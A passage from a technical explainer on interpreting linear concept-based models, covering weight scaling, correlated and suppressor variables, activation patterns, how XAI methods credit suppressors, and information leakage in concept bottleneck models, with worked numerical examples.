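One can compare concepts by multiplying each concept's weight by the standard deviation of its score, which gives the change in output for a typical difference between photographs. If "sharp" has a weight of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the result is 0.2, the same as for a concept with a weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The comparison depends on the collection of photographs. Among professional photographs, where sharpness hardly varies, the same weight of 2.0 may make almost no difference to the output.

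A contribution measured from a score of zero also depends on where zero falls on the scale. The table shows this for one photograph that scores 0.3 for sharpness on the original scale, where the average is 0.5.

| Scale for "sharp" | Score | Weight | Contribution from zero | Contribution from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0 to 100 | 30 | 0.02 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
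| −1 to 1 | −0.4 | 1.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The three models make identical predictions because the constant $b$ absorbs the shift in the last row. Sharpness raises this photograph's rating on two of the scales and lowers it on the other when its contribution is measured from zero, but it lowers the rating by 0.4 on all three when measured from the average. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the contribution measured from the average, $w_j(c_j - \mu_j)$ with $\mu_j$ the average score, as the value that SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, assigns to a feature of a linear model. The average is usually the better baseline for concept scores, whose zero point is often arbitrary, but using it requires choosing which photographs to average over.

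### Several classes

With several classes, the softmax function turns the classes' weighted sums $z_m$ into probabilities:

$$P_m = \frac{e^{z_m}}{\sum_l e^{z_l}}$$

Suppose a developer adds the same vector $v$ to the weights of every class. Each $z_m$ rises by $v \cdot c$, so the numerator and every term of the denominator grow by the same factor, $e^{v \cdot c}$, which cancels. The weights have changed and no prediction has. For example, subtracting 2.5 from every species' weight on "black wing" has this effect:

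| Species | Original weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| C | −1.0 | −3.5 |

A reader would conclude from the original weights that a black wing is evidence for species A and B, and from the new ones that it is evidence against all three. Only the differences between classes are the same in both columns. Species A's weight is 1.5 higher than species B's, so raising the score by 1 multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) therefore took the difference between the two weight vectors of a two-class network before they interpreted it in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*.

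A penalty on the weights removes this freedom, but only by convention. A squared penalty is smallest when a concept's weights average zero across the classes, and an absolute-value penalty is smallest when their median is zero. In a sparse model, most classes have a weight of zero on any given concept, so a zero means that the concept affects this class's sum the same way it affects a typical class's. The concept can still determine whether the model predicts this class or one with a nonzero weight.

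A positive weight does not even guarantee that a higher score makes the class more likely. The rate at which the probability of class $m$ changes with concept $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial P_m}{\partial c_j} = P_m\Big(W_{mj} - \sum_l P_l W_{lj}\Big),$$

so what matters is whether the class's weight is above or below the average weight, with each class counted by its current probability. Take a photograph for which the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The average weight on "black wing" is 1.25, which is above B's 0.5, so a higher score makes B less likely. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the average is −0.25 and the same increase makes B more likely. A reader who wants to know why the model chose A over B should look at the difference between their weights.

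### Correlated concepts

The condition that every other score stays the same matters because concepts in real images tend to occur together. Two concepts are enough to see the effect. Standardise both scores and the target $y$ to mean 0 and variance 1. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the concepts' correlations with the target, and $p$ their correlation with each other. The least-squares weights minimise the average of $(y - w_1c_1 - w_2c_2)^2$. Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives

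$$r_1 = w_1 + p\,w_2, \qquad r_2 = p\,w_1 + w_2,$$

and solving the two equations gives

$$w_1 = \frac{r_1 - p\,r_2}{1 - p^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{r_2 - p\,r_1}{1 - p^2}.$$

Suppose a linear model predicts people's ratings of photographs from two concepts, "sharp" and "detailed". Ratings correlate 0.30 with sharpness and 0.20 with detail, and sharpness and detail correlate 0.80 with each other. The weights are then 0.14/0.36 = 0.39 for "sharp" and −0.04/0.36 = −0.11 for "detailed". The model therefore lowers its predicted rating for detail, even though people tend to rate detailed photographs higher.

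The equation for $r_2$ shows how both can be true. Photographs one standard deviation above the mean in detail are, on average, 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in sharpness. The extra sharpness adds 0.8 × 0.39 = 0.31 to the output and the extra detail subtracts 0.11, so the output is 0.20 higher on average. The correlation is measured across all photographs, whereas the weight describes how the output differs with detail among photographs that are equally sharp. Detail varies less among equally sharp photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 1 if the scores follow a normal distribution.

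The weight on "detailed" turns negative when $p$ exceeds $r_2/r_1$, or 0.67. In the table, only the correlation between the concepts changes, while each concept's correlation with the ratings stays fixed.

| Correlation between concepts | Weight on "sharp" | Weight on "detailed" | Variance in ratings explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 13.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 9.3% |
| 0.67 | 0.30 | 0 | 9.0% |
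| 0.80 | 0.39 | −0.11 | 9.4% |
| 0.95 | 1.13 | −0.87 | 16.4% |

Sharpness alone explains 9.0% of the variance. At a correlation of 0.80, adding "detailed" with its negative weight raises that by only 0.4 percentage points. Including "detailed" therefore barely changes the model's accuracy, although someone reading the weights would see a penalty for detail.

Small changes in the data can also flip a weight's sign. If detail correlated 0.25 with the ratings instead of 0.20, its weight would be +0.03 instead of negative. With 1,000 photographs, the standard error of each weight is about 0.05 when the concepts correlate 0.80, compared with about 0.03 when they are uncorrelated. *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics*, which used labelled features of 96 images to model how the brain represents objects, notes that correlation between predictors makes a model's weights less stable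 without harming its performance. The negative weights in VisionReward, a model that scores generated images by predicted human preference, could likewise mean either that people dislike a concept or that the model is adjusting for a related one.

### Suppressors

A concept can get a large weight even when it has no relationship with the target. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) gave a simple example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One channel records the brain signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, so $x_1 = s + d$. Another records only the disturbance, so $x_2 = d$. Subtracting the second channel from the first gives $x_1 - x_2 = s$, so the weights (1, −1) recover the signal perfectly. Both weights have the same magnitude, although $x_2$ contains no information about $s$. A variable like $x_2$ is called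 a suppressor.

The same thing could happen with concepts. Suppose a bird species has yellow plumage that looks yellower in evening light. The "yellow plumage" score correctly measures how yellow the bird looks, which depends on both pigment and light, and the "warm light" score measures the light, so a good classifier subtracts the light score from the plumage score. A reader who sees the negative weight on "warm light" might conclude that the species avoids the evening sun, even if people photograph it in that light as often as any other bird.

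In the two-concept formula, a suppressor has $r_2 = 0$, so its weight is $w_2 = -p\,r_1/(1-p^2)$. This weight is nonzero whenever the suppressor correlates with a concept that is itself correlated with the target. Including the suppressor can make predictions much more accurate. If $s$ and $d$ have equal variance, $x_1$ alone explains half the variance of $s$, and the two concepts together explain all of it.

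Suppressors can be ordinary variables. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model predicts better if it corrects for age, which it does by giving age a nonzero weight. They suggest that lighting, weather and objects that block the view could play the same role in images.

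A suppressor can also have the larger weight. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues constructed two classes whose averages differ by 3 in $x_1$ and not at all in $x_2$, with correlated noise in both. The best linear classifier gives $x_2$ twice the weight of $x_1$, and both weights are positive. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for $x_1$ alone, 0.04 for $x_2$ alone, and 0.92 for the two combined.

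However, the factor of two depends on the units. The values of $x_2$ vary much less than those of $x_1$, and after standardisation the suppressor's weight is less than half the size of the weight on $x_1$. With only two standardised variables, a pure suppressor's weight is always $|p|$ times the size of the informative variable's weight, so it can never be larger. This limit does not hold with more concepts. If ten concepts each equal $s + d$ plus a little noise of their own, the model spreads its positive weight over all ten but subtracts $d$ through the suppressor alone. If the noise has variance 0.1 and $s$ and $d$ each have variance 1, the suppressor's standardised weight is almost seven times the size of any informative concept's weight.

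Sparsity helps only partly. In the photograph example, an absolute-value penalty of 0.022 per unit of weight, added to half the mean squared error, is enough to remove the −0.11 weight on "detailed". Removing "warm light" from the standardised bird example requires a penalty of 0.29, which also cuts the weight on "yellow plumage" from 1.41 to 0.41. A sparse model will therefore keep a suppressor that greatly improves accuracy. Haufe and colleagues wrote in 2026 that sparse models leave fewer features to investigate, but that a nonzero weight in one can still belong to a suppressor.

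### Activation patterns

The remedy that Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues proposed reverses the direction of the model. The aggregator computes its output $\hat y = w^\top x$ from the variables. One can instead ask how each variable changes with the output, by fitting $x_j = a_j \hat y$ plus an error that is uncorrelated with $\hat y$. The best $a_j$ is the covariance of $x_j$ with the output, divided by the variance of the output. That variance is the same for every variable, so dropping it leaves the comparison unchanged:

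$$a = \mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat y) = \mathrm{Cov}(x)\,w$$

They call $a$ the activation pattern. They proved that each linear model has exactly one such reversed model, so the weights and the data together determine the pattern. For the photographs,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.39 \\ -0.11 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.30 \\ 0.20 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The result has no negative sign and matches the pair of correlations that the example started from. In the suppressor example, if $s$ and $d$ have variance 1, the covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by the weights (1, −1) gives (1, 0), so the suppressor's entry in the pattern is zero.

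The activation pattern for the photographs recovers their original correlations because least-squares weights equal the inverse of the covariance matrix times the covariances with the target, and multiplying by the covariance matrix undoes the inverse. Haufe and colleagues point out that the activation pattern of a least-squares model therefore shows only what one could learn by comparing each variable with the target separately, without fitting a model. The pattern differs from those comparisons when the model is trained with a penalty or another measure of error, as most concept models are. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* therefore requires computing the pattern from the model's output rather than the true label, since a pattern computed from the label would explain the task instead of the model. It extends the method to non-linear models by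 computing a pattern for a linear approximation around each input.

The activation pattern also avoids the problem of non-unique weights, because it depends only on the scores and the output. If different sets of weights on "black wings", "black tail" and "black plumage" give the same output for every bird, they all have the same activation pattern. With several classes, one has to compute the pattern for the difference between two classes' sums, because adding the same vector to every class's weights changes the individual sums but not their difference.

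Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 measurements from 64 channels in a square grid. The signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and random noise 30%. The signal and distractor overlapped in one corner, and the distractor also appeared without the signal in another. The table shows how closely each quantity correlated with the true layout of the signal.

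| Quantity | Correlation with the true layout |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, absolute-value penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, squared penalty | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the class | 0.87 |
| Activation patterns and plain covariances | 0.96 to 0.99 |

All the fitted models, including the sparse one, have large weights on the corner that contains no signal. The simulated data are a linear mixture with noise unrelated to the signal, as the method assumes, so these results show how well the method works under favourable conditions.

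Plain correlation did worse than covariance because dividing by a channel's standard deviation penalises channels where both signal and noise are strong. Covariances are comparable across electrodes because electrodes all measure voltage, but concept scores such as "sharp" and "yellow plumage" have no common unit. Changing one score from a fraction to a percentage would multiply its entry in the pattern by 100. Standardising the scores makes the entries comparable, but it also penalises concepts where both signal and noise are strong, as correlation does.

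### Which explanation methods credit a suppressor

Reading the weights directly is only one way to explain a linear model. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what many popular methods return for a problem with two variables whose noise is correlated. Only $x_1$ differs between the two classes. The best classifier's weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ are proportional to $1$ and $-c\,s_1/s_2$, where $c$ is the correlation of the noise and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are its standard deviations in the two variables. The researchers counted a method as wrong if it gave $x_2$ any importance, because they require an important feature to have a statistical relationship with the target.

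| Method | What it measures for one variable | Credits the suppressor? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight or gradient | Change in output per unit | Yes |
| SHAP, ignoring correlations | Weight times distance from the average | Yes |
| SHAP, respecting correlations | Change in expected output as variables become known | Yes |
| LIME | Weight in a linear approximation around one input | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient added up along a path from a baseline | Yes |
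| Counterfactuals | Change needed to flip the decision | Yes |
| Permutation importance | Rise in error after shuffling its values | Yes |
| Pixel flipping | Rise in error after setting its weight to zero | Yes |
| Partial dependence plot | Average output when its value is set by hand | Yes |
| M-plot | Average output among inputs with that value | No |
| FIRM | How much those averages vary | No |
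| Shapley values of $R^2$, one fixed model | Share of the explained variance | No |
| Activation pattern | Covariance with the output | No |

The rows for permutation and pixel flipping show that a test that drops one concept at a time will also count a suppressor as important. The methods that give the suppressor zero importance all use the correlations in the data. Using correlations is not sufficient, however, because the version of SHAP that accounts for them still gives the suppressor nonzero importance.

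In the earlier example, $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where $s$ and $d$ are normally distributed around zero with equal variances. For an input with $s = 1$ and $d = 2$, $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 2$ and the output is 1. If SHAP is computed without accounting for the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$, it assigns 3 to $x_1$ and −2 to $x_2$. If the correlation is included, the variables are revealed in each possible order, and each variable's share is the average change in the expected output when it is revealed. Revealing $x_2$ first does not change the expected output, because $x_2$ is unrelated to $s$. Revealing it after $x_1$ lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1. The average change is −0.25, so the suppressor $x_2$ still gets a share, but a smaller one.

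In the benchmark *Scrutinizing XAI*, Wilming and colleagues ran many of these methods on simulated 8 × 8 images laid out like those in the neuroimaging simulation. They scored each method on how well it ranked class-related pixels above the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and two permutation methods levelled off near 0.6, while activation patterns and FIRM came close to 1 when the signal was strong. Some methods, including permutation importance, rated the corner with only the signal as less important than the corner with only the distractor.

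These scores depend on what the benchmark counts as correct. It counts a pixel as important if the pixel varies with the class, and the activation pattern measures how a pixel varies with the classifier's output. An accurate classifier's output closely follows the class, so the pattern is bound to do well. The results are good evidence that people cannot use weights, SHAP or LIME to find features related to the target, but not that those methods misdescribe the model.

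The criterion also misses the problem with "detailed". Detail does correlate with the ratings, so a method may mark it as important and still pass, even if the method's output shows detail counting against a photograph. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their theoretical paper. Real suppressors will rarely be completely unrelated to the target, and it is unclear what importance a suppressor should have when it carries a little of the signal.

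### Whether the suppressor's weight is a mistake

A good defense of the weights is that the bird classifier does subtract the "warm light" score, so the weight correctly gives the effect of changing that score, and a birdwatcher who corrects a wrong light score will usually improve the prediction. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues agree that such weights don't indicate a poor fit, since the model needs them to remove noise. *Scrutinizing XAI* likewise distinguishes features that influence the model from features related to the target, and puts the suppressor in the first group.

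The activation pattern, in turn, can misrepresent the calculation. When sharpness and detail have a correlation of 0.67, the weight on "detailed" is exactly zero, so a developer could delete that score without changing any prediction. The activation pattern is still 0.30 for "sharp" and 0.20 for "detailed". The value for "detailed" is above zero because detail tends to accompany sharpness, which the model does use.

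The same dispute appears in the literature on Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts that Janzing and colleagues recommended setting features by hand for almost every purpose, arguing that the alternative confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues argued the opposite for risk management, because setting one of two correlated features by hand evaluates the model on combinations that never occur. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) resolves the dispute with a distinction from Chen and colleagues, that explanations which ignore correlations are true to the model, while those which respect them are true to the data.

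The objection about impossible combinations has little force against claims about how a linear aggregator calculates its output, because the formula is known and holds for every combination of scores. The objection does matter when someone uses a weight to describe photographs, since there may be few photographs that differ in detail but are equally sharp.

Haufe and colleagues (2026) object to the reply by questioning what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In their example, $x_1 = y - x_2$, so the weights (1, 1) recover $y$ exactly. The output is statistically independent of $x_2$. If the real quantity behind $x_2$ rises, $x_1$ falls by the same amount and the output does not change.

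In a concept model, a concept score can change separately from the thing it measures. If the evening sun comes out, the scores for "yellow plumage" and "warm light" rise together, and the classifier's output stays the same because their effects cancel. If someone edits only the "warm light" score, the output falls. The weight on "warm light" therefore shows that the classifier uses that score, but not that its output depends on the actual light, which in this example it does not.

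An auditor might find a nonzero weight on a protected attribute, such as sex, in a model that ranks job applicants. As Haufe and colleagues note, the model may be using a relationship between sex and job performance, or it may be removing an irrelevant effect of sex from another variable. In the second case, deleting the attribute could make the rankings depend more on sex. To tell which case applies, the auditor needs to know how the variables relate to one another, which the weights do not show. A developer who only wants to know which inputs could be removed without changing the predictions can look for weights of zero.

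### Which account each number supports

For the model with a correlation of 0.80 between sharpness and detail, each number for "detailed" supports a different statement.

| Number | Value | Statement it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | −0.11 | Raising this score alone by one standard deviation lowers the output by 0.11 |
| Contribution from the average, for a photograph two standard deviations above average in detail | −0.22 | This score lowered this photograph's output by 0.22 compared with an average score |
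| Activation pattern | 0.20 | In this collection, photographs with higher outputs tend to be more detailed |
| Correlation with ratings | 0.20 | In this collection, photographs with higher ratings tend to be more detailed |

The weight and the contribution describe exactly how the model calculates its output. The activation pattern describes how the model's outputs vary across a particular collection of photographs. Applying the same model to other photographs would change the pattern, so it cannot replace the weight as a description of the model.

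None of the four numbers is enough to determine how changing a photograph would affect its rating. In one possible case, viewers like sharpness and mildly dislike detail, so that ratings equal 0.39 times sharpness minus 0.11 times detail, plus noise. In another, viewers care only about the subject, and photographers use better cameras for attractive subjects, which makes those photographs both sharper and more detailed. The three correlations can be 0.30, 0.20 and 0.80 in both cases. The fitted weights and the activation pattern, which depend only on these correlations, are then identical too. Yet adding detail to a photograph would lower its rating in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second. Telling the two cases apart would require changing only the detail in photographs and asking people to rate them again.

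## Information in concept scores that their names do not mention

A concept score can be right about its concept and still give the aggregator other information. Suppose a model distinguishes tigers from zebras using a single concept, "striped". The concept predictor correctly finds stripes in both animals, but it scores every tiger 0.9 and every zebra 0.7. The aggregator learns a weight of 10 and a constant of −8.

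| Animal | "Striped" score | Weight × score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.9 | 9 | +1 |
| Zebra | 0.7 | 7 | −1 |

A positive output means "tiger", so the model gets every photograph right. Both animals have stripes, so the presence of stripes can't explain these predictions, although a reader who sees the large positive weight will conclude that it does. The aggregator relies on the gap between 0.9 and 0.7, and this extra information is called leakage. It could come from the orange coat, the grass in the background or anything else that affects the concept predictor.

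If a zoologist confirms that a zebra is striped and corrects its score from 0.7 to 1.0, the output rises from −1 to +2 and the model misclassifies the zebra as a tiger. With hard scores (0 or 1), both animals would score 1 for stripes, and no weight on that score could separate them.

Whether the gap between 0.9 for tigers and 0.7 for zebras counts as leakage depends on what "striped" means. If the score measured how much of the coat the stripes cover, and tigers had more coverage, the gap would be part of the concept. If "striped" is a yes-or-no concept, the scores should reflect only the concept predictor's confidence that the animal is striped. But if that confidence is always slightly lower for zebras, the score also carries information about the species, which is leakage.

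### The first demonstrations

Researchers first linked leakage to joint training, in which the label error can add extra information to the concept scores. Margeloiu and colleagues reported leakage in jointly trained models in 2021 and recommended training the concept predictor without the label. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed that this is not enough to prevent leakage.

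One experiment used images of handwritten digits, with every 4 and 5 left out and equal numbers of odd and even digits. The two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct answer to both was "no" for every image, so the true concept labels could predict whether a digit was odd or even no better than chance. The researchers trained the concept predictor first and froze it. A small neural network trained on its two scores then predicted odd or even correctly 69% of the time.

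The scores helped because a soft score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and different digits lie at different distances. Both scores followed the direction in which the images vary most, with correlations of −0.72 and −0.67. Position along that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. A linear aggregator fitted to these scores could therefore put a large weight on "is a 4" even though the collection contains no 4s. Mahinpei and colleagues similarly warn that a model's predicted probability of "increased tremors" may predict Parkinson's disease well even if tremors and the disease are not strongly correlated in the data.

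Another experiment left out a concept that the task needed. Each example came from three independent numbers, each as likely to be positive as negative, and was labelled "yes" if at least two were positive. The model received seven non-linear functions of the numbers, and its only concepts were the signs of the first two. If those signs agree, they determine the label. If they differ, which happens half the time, the label depends on the third sign, and a prediction from the two concepts is right only half the time. Perfect concept labels therefore allow at most 75% accuracy and an AUC of at most 0.875, where AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" above a random "no" (with ties counted as half). A network trained on the true concept labels had an AUC of exactly 0.875, and the jointly trained concept model had an AUC of 0.999.

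Each of the concept model's two scores contained some information about the missing concept, and either score alone predicted the third sign with an AUC of about 0.75. Even when Mahinpei and colleagues supplied all three concepts, each score predicted the other two signs with an AUC above 0.6, although the signs are independent and a score with information only about its own sign would have an AUC of 0.5. Because of this extra information, the trained second stage made the first sign look more important than it is, even though the label treats the three signs alike.

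Giving the model a spare, unnamed score did not fix the problem, because that score did not reliably pick up the missing sign. Concept whitening, a method that makes the concept representations uncorrelated, did not help either. Uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other. For example, a number drawn from a distribution symmetric around zero is uncorrelated with its square, even though the number determines the square.

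Training the aggregator on predicted concept probabilities instead of true concept labels is known to improve label predictions but make concept predictions less accurate and interventions less effective. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) traced this trade-off to two flaws. The concept list may be too short for the task, and the concept predictor may be too simple to represent how concepts occur together.

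A model that samples each hard concept score separately ignores which concepts occur together. Suppose a blurred photograph is equally likely to show a species with black wings and a long beak or one with white wings and a short beak. The model will predict black wings with a short beak a quarter of the time, though neither species has that combination. Havasi and colleagues instead made the concept predictor autoregressive, so that it predicts one concept at a time and takes its earlier predictions into account. To make up for missing concepts, they added a side channel of extra yes-or-no values that the model learns on its own.

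### Measuring leakage

The simplest test for leakage compares a model's accuracy with the best accuracy anyone could reach from the true concept labels. If the model exceeds that limit, it must be using information beyond those labels. In the task with three signs, the limit follows from the rule. For photographs, researchers have to estimate it by training a predictor on the annotations, and a weak predictor would set the limit too low. A model with leakage can still score below the limit if its mistakes lower accuracy more than leakage raises it.

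A looser test compares accuracy with soft and hard scores from the same concept predictor. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) applies this test to artificial data in which the concepts carry no information about the label. Accuracy was high with soft scores and fell to about 50% with hard ones, so leakage explains the difference. But adding an estimate of the concept predictor's uncertainty to the hard scores improved accuracy on other datasets, where concepts were ambiguous or overlapping. Thresholding removes this legitimate uncertainty along with leaked information, so the gap between soft and hard accuracy can overstate leakage.

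Information theory gives a more general definition. Write $a$ for the true concept labels, $c$ for the scores and $y$ for the class. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, and the mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the information that soft scores give about the class beyond what the hard concepts give:

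$$I(y; c \mid a) = H(y \mid a) - H(y \mid a, c)$$

With equal numbers of tigers and zebras, knowing that an animal is striped leaves one bit of uncertainty about which it is. The score removes all of that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit.

Two other measures examine concepts one at a time. Concepts-task leakage occurs when a concept's score is more informative about the class than the concept's true label is. Interconcept leakage occurs when a score is more informative about another concept than the true label is. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes the two conditions as

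$$I(c_i; y) > I(a_i; y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(c_i; a_j) > I(a_i; a_j).$$

These comparisons can miss leakage. If a "striped" score is often wrong, it loses information that the true label would have given about the class, and this loss can cancel the leaked information in the first inequality. The conditional mutual information $I(y; c \mid a)$ avoids this problem because it measures what the score adds about the class once the true label is known.

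All these measures use the annotations as ground truth. In the usual version of the CUB bird dataset, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, and Espinosa Zarlenga points out that all 112 labels together fully determine the species. $H(y \mid a)$ is then zero, so the conditional leakage is zero whatever the scores contain. Even a concept predictor that recognises the species and looks up its attributes would show no leakage by this measure. Researchers who want to study leakage on CUB therefore have to delete some of the concepts.

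*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) found that concepts-task leakage and interconcept leakage both predict how well a model responds to interventions. A high leakage score is therefore a reasonable warning that corrections to concept scores may not work as intended, but a developer would still have to find out which weights the leakage affects.

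### Why standard training allows leakage

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega argue that leakage follows from the training objective. The concept error rewards a score from which one can recover the concept. It never rewards leaving anything else out. In the worst case, a score could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective. A clean score $c_j$ would have to satisfy a further condition,

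$$I(c_j; x \mid a_j) = 0,$$

which means that once someone knows the concept label $a_j$, the image $x$ reveals nothing more about the score. The tiger model violates this condition, since the photographs of striped animals still determine whether the score is 0.9 or 0.7.

Logits can carry especially large amounts of extra information. Suppose two striped animals get logits of 5 and 9 for "striped". The usual concept error, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, is 0.0067 for the first and 0.0001 for the second, so training does almost nothing to bring the two logits together. But an aggregator that gives "striped" a weight of 1 produces outputs that differ by 4.

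When the concept list is incomplete, joint training also encourages the model to put extra information in its concept scores, because that information lowers the label error. But this leakage can occur even when the information does not help predict the label. Using MPI3D, a collection of images of objects on a robot arm, Almudévar and colleagues left the arm's vertical position out of the concept list and made it irrelevant to the label. A standard model's concept scores still removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about that position.

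Their remedy trains the model to make every score predictable from its concept label. With the distributions they chose, this adds to the loss a penalty proportional to

$$\gamma \sum_j (c_j - t_j)^2,$$

where $t_j$ is 3 if a yes-or-no concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. They also add random noise to the scores during training. The penalty pulls every striped animal towards a score of 3, which closes the gap between the tiger and the zebra.

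### What the remedies cost

Almudévar and colleagues tested the penalty by withholding some attributes from the concept list. They measured the percentage of uncertainty about those attributes that the scores removed, beyond what the true concept labels removed. The table lists this percentage as "leaked", next to accuracy on the label.

| Model | MPI3D leaked | MPI3D accuracy | CIFAR-10 leaked | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CUB leaked | CUB accuracy |
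|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 19.8% | 72.1% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Standard concept model | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embeddings | 43.2% | 100.0% | 27.2% | 73.1% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 28.2% | 24.2% | 18.2% | 68.9% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 18.0% | 72.4% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

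On MPI3D, the task was to name the object's shape, which the listed concepts hardly help to predict. The standard model was right 99.9% of the time, but with the strong penalty, accuracy fell to 24.9%. Most of the standard model's accuracy therefore came from information outside its concept list, even though its weights were attached only to listed concepts.

The results on photographs are much less clear. On CIFAR-10, the strong penalty lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and reduced the leaked information by only 0.9 points. On CUB, the leaked share fell from 3.8% to 2.4%, but each figure varies by about a point between runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all leaked information remains difficult for highly varied images. Concept accuracy on CUB changed only from 96.3% to 95.8%, so it is nearly useless for detecting leakage.

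The "leaked" figures can also overstate or understate how much extra information reaches the aggregator. For the hard autoregressive model, they describe the numbers before thresholding, which the aggregator never receives. The model's accuracy of 24.2% on MPI3D indicates that little of the extra information got through. The figure is too low on Shapes3D, a collection of computer-generated images of simple solids. With the weak penalty, the scores leaked only 2.5% of the information about the withheld wall and floor colours, yet the model identified every shape, whereas it identified about 30% with the strong penalty. The scores must have leaked the shape itself, which the measure did not count.

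In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov and colleagues penalise all the information that the concept scores carry about the image, while rewarding information about the label. This often raises accuracy. The soft, jointly trained model went from 70.8% to 72.7% on CUB, and from 79.7% to as much as 86.0% on aPY, another collection of annotated photographs. Results on AwA2, a collection of animal photographs, were mixed, and one hard model fell from 83.6% to 82.3%. They also report less leakage, but removing leaked information that a model had been using should lower its accuracy. The gains therefore probably come from discarding noise, and are not themselves evidence that the leakage has gone.

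Hard scores are a simpler remedy. In the same experiments, the jointly trained models lost 5.8 points on CUB and 2.3 points on AwA2 when switched from soft to hard scores. With independent training, soft and hard models reached almost the same accuracy on CUB, 63.9% and 64.4%. This makes sense because an aggregator trained only on true labels never learns to exploit small differences between soft scores. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute the low accuracy of independently trained hard models to the two stages being unable to adapt to each other. Autoregressive prediction recovered much of the loss on CUB, reaching 76.1%, although an ordinary network reached 91.9%.

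Hard (yes-or-no) scores can also carry information that the concept names do not mention. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random hard concepts captured a surprising amount of information about digit images. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) also describes leakage through irrelevant hard concepts.

Hard scores can leak information beyond the true labels only where they disagree with those labels. But if each of 100 hard scores is wrong on 3% of images, the pattern of errors can carry up to about 19 bits per image, and identifying one of 200 species takes fewer than 8. Real errors are unlikely to encode information this efficiently, but high concept accuracy alone cannot rule out leakage.

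### Residual connections and concept embeddings

Leaked information travels inside the named scores, whereas a side channel bypasses them. The hybrid post-hoc models of Yuksekgonul and colleagues have a residual connection, which adds a second linear function of the image embedding $z$ to the weighted sum of concepts. Since the concept scores are themselves a linear function of the embedding, $c = Pz$, the output is

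$$b + w^\top c + u^\top z = b + (P^\top w + u)^\top z.$$

Only the sum in brackets affects the predictions, so for any concept weights $w$, some residual $u$ gives exactly the same model. One could set every concept weight to zero, or reverse every sign, and adjust $u$ to compensate. An unrestricted residual therefore makes the weights ambiguous even for a single concept, whereas without the residual they were ambiguous only when there were more concepts than dimensions or when the embeddings left some dimensions unused.

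A developer can pick one solution by fitting the concept weights first and the residual afterwards. Those weights then describe the best model that uses concepts alone, but the residual may reverse their effect. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* makes the related point that residual connections let through information that concept training cannot shape.

Concept embedding models, introduced in 2022, give each concept a vector instead of a single number. For every image, the network computes one vector for the case that concept $i$ is present, $e_i^+(x)$, and one for the case that it is absent, $e_i^-(x)$. It mixes them according to the predicted probability $p_i$:

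$$e_i(x) = p_i\, e_i^+(x) + (1 - p_i)\, e_i^-(x)$$

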